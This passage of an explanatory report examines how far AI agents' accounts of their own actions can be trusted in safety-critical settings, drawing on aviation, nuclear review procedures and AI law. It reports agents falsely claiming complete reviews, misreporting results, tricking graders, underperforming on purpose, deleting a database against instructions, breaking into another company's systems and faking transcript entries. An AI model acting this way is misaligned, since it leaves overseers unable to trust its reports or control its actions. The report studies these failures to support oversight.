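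Hawk is a rule-based system. For each aircraft it handles, it marks as relevant any other aircraft that might come closer than the permitted minimum of 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. It decides only the next instruction, so controllers had to infer any longer plan from its actions so far.

Falcon uses optimisation to search for the best combination of plans. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon looks for the aircraft's most efficient route and identifies any other aircraft in the way. It then looks for further aircraft that constrain those, and plans for the whole group together. The display draws these plans as lines on the radar picture.

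The controllers asked whether each agent had picked out the right aircraft and whether its instructions made sense given those aircraft. In one case, Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it. The controllers disagreed because the difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles. In another, they could not understand why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation.

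Falcon showed the controllers more, but they found its plans harder to interpret. Their trust also depended on whether an agent repeated a mistake. One controller described becoming steadily more negative as an agent again failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft.

Bainbridge doubted that people have a standard for judging a computer's decisions, but these controllers had one because they still do the same job themselves. Their standard might weaken if they spent some years mostly watching Falcon.

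The aircraft that Hawk marked as relevant were those its rules had identified, and Falcon's lines showed the plans it had calculated. This also gave the displays an advantage over a language model's explanation, which could list aircraft that had no influence on the model's instruction.

These findings are preliminary and come from simulation. Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part, and they studied how people interpreted the agents' behaviour rather than how many planted errors people caught.

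### When controllers want an explanation

Air traffic controllers do not always want to know why software recommends something. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers from four countries to imagine that an AI had detected a conflict and proposed a solution. The controllers then discussed 11 purposes for which they might want an explanation.

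All eight participants wanted an explanation when writing a report, and seven wanted one when justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted explanations to learn from the AI or to understand why it treated two similar conflicts differently. Participants were less likely to want an explanation when the AI's advice matched their own assessment. Fennedy and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which controllers preferred a display with no explanation, and one project in which controllers complained that the explanations highlighted features with little operational relevance.

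A busy controller can reasonably skip the explanation when the advice looks right. But an operator with the same habit would not examine the reason given for stopping pump B if the stop looked right, and the supervisor still needs that reason when deciding about pump C.

The wish for help with reports creates another risk, because a controller may copy the AI's explanation into an official report, where it looks like a human account. An investigator who later compares the report with the system's message will find that they agree, but this isn't evidence that the account is accurate, because one is a copy of the other. The report should identify which statements came from the system and which the controller checked.

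### What readback can catch

Controllers have an older method for checking communication with pilots, called a readback. The pilot repeats an instruction, such as to climb to a certain altitude, and the controller corrects any errors. Nuclear plant operators use a three-step version, in which the person who gave the instruction also confirms that it was repeated correctly.

Readback works because the sender knows the original instruction and can catch a misheard number if listening carefully. It cannot show whether the instruction was right to begin with or whether the receiver carried it out. A pilot may correctly repeat one altitude and then set another on the autopilot. In some European airspace, controllers can catch this error because the aircraft automatically transmits the altitude its crew has selected. Radar and altitude reports then show whether the aircraft is flying as instructed.

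Nobody ordered the pump change, so the supervisor at 03:12 has no original instruction to compare with the message. Asking the system to repeat its explanation can at most confirm the wording.

Readback would be more useful before the system acts. If the agent requests a stop for pump B, the equipment that receives the request could repeat the pump's name and the command on the operator's screen, so the operator could catch a command addressed to the wrong pump. The readback would still not show that the suction pressure was low or that pump B had stopped.

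### The review after an unplanned reactor shutdown

The nuclear industry has a much fuller procedure for establishing what happened. In July 1983, after the Salem failures, the NRC sent Generic Letter 83-28 to the owners of American reactors. Each owner had to describe its programme for systematically reviewing unplanned shutdowns and deciding whether it was safe to restart. NRC staff then judged the programmes against more detailed guidelines.

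The review begins with the sequence-of-events record and continuous records of quantities such as pressure and water level. NRC staff recommended a time resolution of about a tenth of a second for the sequence of events, and continuous records running from about five minutes before the shutdown until at least ten minutes after it. Each plant also needed guidelines for preserving hardware and software that an independent reviewer might want to examine.

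The reviewers then compare what happened with the plant's safety analysis and equipment specifications, which describe how its protective systems should respond, and with records of earlier shutdowns. They have to find out why the reactor shut down and whether the safety equipment worked properly. At Salem, checking the equipment would have drawn attention to the jammed breakers.

When the two sequences differ, the reviewers have to find out why. A valve may have moved late, or its position switch may have reported the movement late. If two recorders' clocks disagree by half a second, events that happened in the right order can appear reversed. The reviewers may need to test a component, compare clocks or interview the operators before they can decide. They should not accept the explanation that fits best merely because the plant is ready to restart.

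Under the staff guidelines, the review leader should rank at least as high as a shift supervisor and should hold or have held a senior operator's licence for the plant. A second member should have engineering training in how the plant behaves during such events. Both should agree before recommending restart. Near-term repairs should be complete, and the team should have established that the main safety systems responded within their limits. If either person objects, the plant should stay shut down until a wider review committee has examined the event.

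When nobody can find the cause, a competent group such as the plant operations review committee should assess the case independently before anyone authorises restart. Generic Letter 83-28 gives this as an example of a case needing such assessment. An unknown cause therefore does not rule out restarting, but the original team should not make that decision alone.

The assessors are independent of the first team, but they may still be reading records from the same faulty sensor. The procedure works best when the committee can request new measurements as well as review the old ones.

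Most of this procedure could be adapted to a language-model agent. The plant could preserve the version of the model, its instructions, the readings it received and its tool calls. It could also compare the order of events with its written procedure for changing pumps. But no safety analysis sets out what the agent should have done in every situation, so reviewers would often have to judge whether an unusual action was a fault.

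The rule for unknown causes would also be harder to apply. An agent may respond differently to identical inputs, so reviewers might rarely know with confidence why it acted, and many events would then go to the committee. A plant might respond by accepting "the model sometimes does this" as a cause, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. It would be safer to restrict the agent's control of the pumps until reviewers could at least establish how often it behaved this way and what the consequences might be.

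A reactor shutdown also creates a pause because someone has to authorise the restart. The pump changeover at 03:12 has no such pause, so the supervisor has to create one by limiting what the system may do next.

### Which AI rules apply, and when

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. It is unclear whether this covers a system that runs feedwater pumps. The Act defines a safety component broadly enough to include equipment whose failure endangers people or property. But its explanatory text describes safety components in critical infrastructure as protecting the infrastructure without being necessary for it to function, which may exclude feedwater control because a power station cannot function without it. The same text excludes software that only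 follows rules written by people, so most conventional controllers would fall outside the Act.

Owners do not have to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by European safety law. The National Law Review reported both new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

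American guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with agencies from Australia, Britain and other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes. The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology. They also recommend designs that send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network.

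Europe's aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published guidance on machine learning in 2024. It describes what the agency expects from developers but does not have the force of the AI Act.

### Duties to keep records

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their working life. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Under related articles, companies that supply or use such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

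For a system that controls pumps, Article 12 does not list the events the log must contain or require separate equipment to record them. A supplier could perhaps comply with a log written by the AI software itself, and a fault in that software could then corrupt both the message and the log.

The Act offers some protection for evidence after a serious incident. Article 73 requires the supplier to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The plant operations team would still need to preserve the sensor readings and breaker times, which may be in other systems.

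EASA asks developers to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain an AI system's behaviour after a flight or other operation. CISA and its partners also recommend logging and monitoring. Generic Letter 83-28 is more specific than any of these AI rules about what the records are for. People must be able to use them to reconstruct the event and determine whether the safety equipment worked.

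### Duties to explain

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can understand the system's capabilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. These measures must be in proportion to the risk.

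None of this requires the system to give a reason for each action. A pump controller with clear displays, good instructions and a working stop button might satisfy Article 14 without explaining why it stopped pump B. Article 86 of the Act gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, but it expressly excludes critical infrastructure.

EASA's guidance deals most directly with explanations. Fennedy and colleagues quote its definition of explainability, which calls for "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results. The information should have the right level of detail and arrive at the right time. EASA distinguishes explanations for the system's users from those for its designers and auditors, whose needs may differ greatly.

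The word "reliable" comes close to requiring that an explanation be faithful, because a false reason is not reliable information about how the system produced a result. But a developer could more easily show that controllers understood an explanation than that it was true. A regulator who accepted good ratings from controllers as enough evidence would be checking only part of the definition.

### Duties to verify independently

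When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, Article 14 of the AI Act generally forbids acting on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Some exceptions apply in areas such as policing and border control. The Act has no equivalent rule for a system that reports the condition of a pump.

For critical infrastructure, the Act also lets the supplier assess its own compliance without an outside body. An aviation regulator would examine a developer's evidence before approving a system, but that review covers the design and doesn't provide a second source for each statement the system makes in service. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to validate AI output, but this advice is not legally binding.

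The NRC's post-shutdown review and its guidance on common-cause failure come closest to what the supervisor needs, although the NRC wrote both for conventional equipment. In 2028, a European power station could meet the AI Act's requirements for logs, trained overseers and a stop button and still have only one suction pressure sensor, with no second sensor to check it against.

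## How closely AI agents' reports match their recorded actions

A log helps the supervisor only if somebody compares it with the system's account. Researchers have done this for thousands of tasks done by coding agents, which use language models to read and edit software files and run commands. Ordinary software records each tool call an agent makes, so a researcher can check a claim such as "I read the file" against a record that the agent did not write.

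### Files that agents claimed to have read

An AI agent overclaims when it reports work or results that its own record shows it did not do or obtain. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured overclaiming with five tasks, together called OverclaimBench. The agents had to audit a billing service's security, review a cloud system's configuration, decide whether a payments program was ready for release, vet mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work. Each task involved 100 to 519 files. Smyth and colleagues ran each of 12 models 20 times on each task, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

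Nobody told the agents to cheat, and nobody broke their tools. The instructions asked them to describe how they had scoped their review, so an agent that skipped files could still report honestly by admitting it.

The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tool calls returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. That line could turn up incidentally in a search or be read by a subagent, a second agent to which the first had delegated part of the work. Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%.

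In 409 of those 774 runs, the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call these two groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, misleading. In the other 152, the agent admitted that it had not covered everything. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Runs with untouched files | Of these, claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
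|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

The models differed more in how they misled users than in whether they did. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention what it had skipped. Claude Opus 5 never left skipped work unmentioned, but it often made a false claim. Which model looks more honest depends on how seriously one takes omissions. The rates also varied widely between tasks, so a different set of tasks might change how the models rank.

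In one of the extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other claims were more ambiguous, like "started pump C". GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. An agent can compile a file, which translates it into a form a computer can run, without seeing its contents.

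An agent's claim to have read every file was poor evidence that it had. Agents made 775 claims of a complete review but touched every file in only 366 runs, so at least 409 of the claims, or slightly more than half, were false.

These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The lenient rule, however, lowers the rates because it accepts some very shallow reading. In 17.8% of the runs in which agents touched every file, they read less than half of the lines. The study also does not count it as overclaiming that one agent reported reading all 240 proofs after reading 57% of their lines.

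### Why false claims went with missed defects

Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm whose response someone had switched off. They then counted how many the agents failed to report.

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
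| Skipped files and admitted it | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Most of the difference probably comes from unread files, because agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not. The false claim itself did not cause the misses.

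The agents that admitted a gap did worst, partly because many of these runs were on the proof task, where the defects were hardest to find. So honesty about coverage is not a sign of better work. But someone who is told that an agent skipped 113 files can have them checked, and would have no reason to look if the agent had claimed complete coverage.

Agents also missed defects in text they had read. When the researchers gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, the runs that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the one it was given. If so, an agent in a control room could make the same mistake by describing the pump changeover its procedure calls for when the readings show something slightly different.

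In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. Among the reviews still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, and Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation does not improve honesty. However, far fewer reviews were incomplete, so the share of all runs that misled the user fell from 46% to about 31%.

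### What a short report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* examines everyday work instead of test tasks. Its data are 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. For each session, the researchers calculated how much of the action log the agent's final report left out:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report refers to ÷ all logged actions)

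The average was 0.906, so reports referred to 9.4% of actions, or about one in eleven.

Much of this omission results from brevity. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session would omit at least 55 actions, or about 93%. Under this method, the accurate sentence "I corrected the date in 20 files" counts as reporting one edit and omitting the other 19.

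The formula also gives every action the same weight. Suppose the agent at 03:12 made 60 tool calls. It took 57 readings, stopped pump B, tried to start pump C and failed, and then started it on the second attempt. A message that mentions only the stop and the successful start has an omission of 97%. The missing readings would not mislead the supervisor, but the supervisor does need to know about the failed start, because pump C may fail to start next time. Adding the failed start to the message would lower the omission only to 95%.

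A high omission score is therefore not evidence of deception, which depends on whether the missing facts would have changed what the reader believed or did. The silent agents in OverclaimBench are different because the user had asked how they scoped the review, and they left out the part of the answer that counted against them.

Omission also barely predicted whether the developer would later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

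### Drift towards the plan

Agents often state a plan before they act, so the researchers also compared each report with both the plan and the log to see which it resembled more. They reduced the plan, report and log to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running a command. They calculated what share of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log. A positive result means the report is more like the plan.

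Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. The median report scored zero, meaning it resembled the agent's plan and its actions equally. Scores shifted toward the plan as agents departed further from it, and when agents departed furthest, their reports resembled the abandoned plan more than what they had done.

Part of this trend follows from the definition. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report cannot match the plan better than it matches the log, and the score cannot be positive. The drift at the far end of the trend is still real, but the 0.55 correlation probably overstates how strongly departure from the plan leads to drift. The measure records the order and type of actions, so a report could drift by this measure and still be right about the outcome.

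In a control room, the order of actions can matter as much as their outcome. If the procedure is to start pump C before stopping pump B, and the agent stopped B first, a report that lists the steps in the procedure's order would hide a few seconds without feedwater. The supervisor would have to get the actual order from the sequence-of-events record.

### Four kinds of false work report

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked at what the false claims were about in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They call a claim unfaithful if it is false or unsupported by the agent's records, a broader meaning than the word has when applied to stated reasons. They began with 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. The pump examples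 are invented.

| Category | Share | Example from coding | A similar error about a pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Calling a job done after sending the work to the wrong place | "Pump C is running", based on a start command |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | Reporting "all clean" from a line showing only that a check ran | "Pressure is normal", based on a signal that the sensor is switched on |
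| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Naming one component as the cause of a fault without isolating it | "A blocked filter caused the drop", with no test of the filter |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Crediting one version of a program with another version's results | "Pump C is healthy", based on a test from before its repair |

In one case of misattributed evidence, an agent sent out a repair to a live service and reported that it was "deployed and healthy". The service had passed a real health check, but the result named an older version because the old program was still running and the new one had not started. A user who checked only that the health check existed would have missed the error.

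Users had noticed all of these errors, so the shares may not hold for errors that nobody caught. To measure how common unfaithful claims were, Yang and colleagues drew a separate sample of 435 reports and compared each with the records that preceded it. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57. Their sessions come from the same public collection, SWE-chat, as those in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, so the two studies are not independent confirmation of each other.

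### One AI system as the judge of another

Few supervisors have time to read 59 log entries after every event, so a plant might use a second AI system to compare the account with the log. The evidence on whether this works is mixed.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* used an AI judge for claims that simple matching rules could not settle. To test the judge, the researchers had 99 of the claims it had assessed coded by hand, with its verdicts hidden. The judge found support in the log for 67% of the claims, while the human coding found it for 36%. They agreed on 56% of the claims, which is only a little better than chance given how often each found support. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the human coding rejected. One claim the human coding rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched the test files but never run them.

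The researchers drew no conclusions from the judge's estimate of how many claims were false. Their estimate of how much of the log the reports omitted is safer, because a lenient judge would make it too low.

Yang and colleagues had better results with a program called FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the records. Its instructions direct it to look for the kinds of error in the table above. FaithDetector flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the sound ones. The same model caught only 60% of the unfaithful claims when the researchers simply asked it to find them. On a score that averages performance on both kinds of claim, FaithDetector reached 93.1% and the simple request 80.4%.

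These figures can go into the calculation used earlier for gauges. Suppose the supervisor thinks a claim in the account has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the AI checker accepts the claim.

| Checker | Wrong claims accepted | Sound claims accepted | Chance that the claim is wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* | 59% | 81% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | 40% | 96% | 10% |
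| FaithDetector | 13% | 98% | 3% |

Approval from FaithDetector is useful evidence that a claim is accurate, unlike approval from the first judge, from which an operator can learn almost nothing. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, and the first judge saw only claims that were hard to settle. FaithDetector's result may also be inflated. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels may share errors with the detector, and that they have not estimated how many unfaithful claims were missing from the list they scored.

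One of FaithDetector's apparent false alarms would have been correct in a control room. An agent claimed that installing a package had created a file. According to the log, the file was missing beforehand and the installation succeeded, so the human annotators accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. That is too strict for routine software, but the operators at Three Mile Island made the same kind of inference when they wrongly concluded that their relief valve had closed.

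Like a human checker, FaithDetector would raise mostly false alarms if wrong claims were rare. If one claim in 1,000 were wrong, only about 4% of its alarms would be justified.

Smyth and colleagues also used an AI judge to sort the incomplete reviews into false claims, silence and admissions. They ran it eight times on each of the 774 reports, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. This shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was right, just as ten identical answers from the system at 03:12 would not confirm the pressure. But this judge had an easier job than the judge that did badly, because ordinary software had already identified the files the agent had not touched, and the judge only had to decide what the report claimed about them.

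All of these judges took the recorded data as given, so none of them could have detected a drifted sensor.

### Training a model to confess

Another approach is to train the agent to report its own failures. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may encourage overclaiming when the graders that reward a model cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing report of it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking was asked to follow its answer with a second output, called a confession. In it, the model listed the instructions that the answer should have followed, assessed whether the answer had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. During training, a separate grader rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affected the reward for the main answer.

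In one example, a user asked for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and labelled them "(12)" and "(18)" to fool the grader. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and found a 4.4% chance that the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess. A supervisor would want to know the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed, which also depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the tests, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

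In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might confess even to a grader it could fool. If a false denial would get past the grader half the time, an honest confession that points to the exact fault should earn the reward more often, because it is easy to verify, and training will favour it. In one experiment, the researchers used the same weak grader for the answers and the confessions. The model learned to trick the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures.

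A commenter on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that this reasoning covers only admissions. If the model reports that nothing went wrong, the grader still has to check the whole answer, which is as hard as before. The commenter expects the method to work while models are bad at predicting which lies they can get away with, and to work less well once they improve. OpenAI describes its results as a small-scale proof of concept, so they cannot settle this.

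A more immediate limit for the supervisor is that a model can confess only what it has detected. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or an error the model had not recognised. An agent that stopped pump B because of undetected sensor drift would therefore have nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues add that a model may honestly answer the questions it is given but leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. In one of their tests, models that had deliberately done badly often reported giving wrong answers but not that the errors were deliberate.

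Models can also confess to things they did not do. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of these admissions may have been accurate, because ordinary models do sometimes invent citations. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gives a clearer example, in which a control model with no planted hidden behaviour made a specific and alarming confession whose details came largely from the question. Neither result comes from OpenAI's confession-trained model, but a supervisor who asks an agent "did you stop the wrong pump?" should not treat a yes as proof.

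### Two incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who had told it to make no changes. According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent correctly reported the deletion but told him that he could not restore the data. He discovered that this was wrong when he tried the restore and it worked.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, relied mainly on two sets of records. One was a copy of the entries that agents had left in a shared software store, which they were using as a message board. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.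 The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Some agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. METR found such false entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out better-hidden tampering, so an action log counts as independent evidence only if the agent cannot alter it.

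METR also had to use AI agents as analysts to read most of the material. One analyst missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, so METR could not rule out that they had misled it on purpose.

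### From coding to control rooms

A coding agent's log is enough to verify most claims about what the agent did, because reading a file or running a test is itself a tool call. Claims about pumps or water cannot be verified from a plant's log in the same way, so these studies test a system's claims about its actions much better than its claims about the plant. They hardly test its explanation of why it acted.

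The tasks also differ. A pump changeover takes a few steps, but the agents in OverclaimBench faced hundreds of files and had an obvious shortcut. An agent might well describe two commands accurately and still overclaim when asked to look through a month of alarms or confirm that every standby pump is ready to start. The 80.4% figure is not an estimate for either kind of task, but the larger checks resemble those in the benchmark.

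More is at stake in a plant, but none of these studies shows that agents report more honestly when the stakes are higher. A developer who doubts that a program works can usually run it again and often undo a bad change, but a supervisor cannot repeat the pump changeover under the conditions at 03:12 or undo the damage to a boiler that has run dry.

A plant could measure how often its own agent's accounts are false by comparing them with breaker records and flow readings over many changeovers. If 300 accounts in a row proved correct, the true rate of false ones could still be as high as 1%, and collecting 300 at one changeover a week would take nearly six years. A simulator could produce them much faster, but the results would apply to the plant only if the agent behaves the same way in both.

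## Whether an AI model's stated reasons are its actual reasons

A breaker record can show that the agent stopped pump B, and a separate gauge can show that the suction pressure was low. Neither shows that the agent stopped the pump because the pressure was low. To test that, someone has to check what the agent does when the pressure or another part of its input is different.

### The hint experiment

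Researchers test a language model's stated reasons by changing one feature of its input. They ask a question and record the answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023). Turpin's team planted cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

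In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a larger test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young's summary, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length did not indicate completeness. Further training that rewarded good results raised the rates a little and then stopped helping. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

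Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint only changed the order of the options. The other five added text, and the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of those runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

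| What the hint told the model | Runs in which it changed the answer | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gave this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |
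| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% |

The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size hardly predicted its rate. Models were least likely to acknowledge the influence of an answer they had supposedly given earlier. An agent that runs pumps for months may have its past decisions among its inputs, so it could plausibly repeat an action because it did the same last week and leave that reason out of its account.

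These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in the Anthropic experiment. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted more as an acknowledgement. A second scoring method, which searched for key phrases before using any judge, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. The phrase search counted any mention of what the professor believed, even though an explanation can mention a factor and still misstate how much it mattered. The judge counted only reasoning that depended on the professor's belief.

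Some of the switches may also have happened by chance, because each model answered each question only once without a hint. The earlier-answer hint changed the answer in 650 of 5,976 runs, or 11%. If rerunning the question without the hint would have produced the same wrong answer 2% of the time, nearly a fifth of those switches had nothing to do with the hint, and the model had nothing to acknowledge. Young used settings meant to make answers repeatable, so the share due to chance may be much smaller.

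### The message leaves out more than the reasoning

The 03:12 message corresponds to a model's final answer, and an operator may never see the reasoning behind it. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their final answers in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap across 10,506 cases. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining 32% or so. So when the answer did not mention the hint, the reasoning did about four times in five.

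Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. That may be too strong, since the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, which left little room for reasons. The effect for the operator is the same either way, because an agent told to keep its messages brief will tend to leave out influences that appear in its reasoning.

### Leaving a reason out and giving a false one

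*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that the hint experiment treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. A model's computation involves a vast number of small operations, so any description in sentences leaves most of them out. The model's stated reasoning could omit the hint and still describe other things that affected the answer.

Researchers ran the hint experiment on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations were classed as unfaithful in every setting. They then tested the same explanations in other ways, including replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been relying on what it wrote. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%.

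Another test separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Part of the effect came through the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. This supports the objection, because such reasoning was a real cause of the answer and wasn't made up afterwards. But it doesn't help the reader much. Suppose a note in the shift log that pump B "sounds rough" leads the agent to treat an ambiguous pressure trend as a fall. The agent's reasoning about pressure would be a real cause of the stop, but the supervisor would never learn about the note.

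Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With a professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. With two other types of hint, the extra attempts made little difference. They take the contrast as a sign that many explanations left out the professor hint because they were incomplete, and not because of something worse. However, a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of attempts would have about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16, and the supervisor normally gets only one message.

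The objection seems right that leaving out one cause does not make the stated cause false. But a supervisor who used the incomplete reason to predict the next changeover could still be wrong.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers can also look for a model's reasons in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers such as 36 and 59. Some pathways estimated the size of the sum while others computed its last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, but it was not the one the model had used.

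The team also examined the model's internal computation and found behavior like that in the hint experiment. When given a calculation and a suggested answer, the model worked backwards from the suggestion and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it.

However, models can sometimes report on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, another Anthropic study from 2025, researchers recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a particular word. They then added this pattern to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one.

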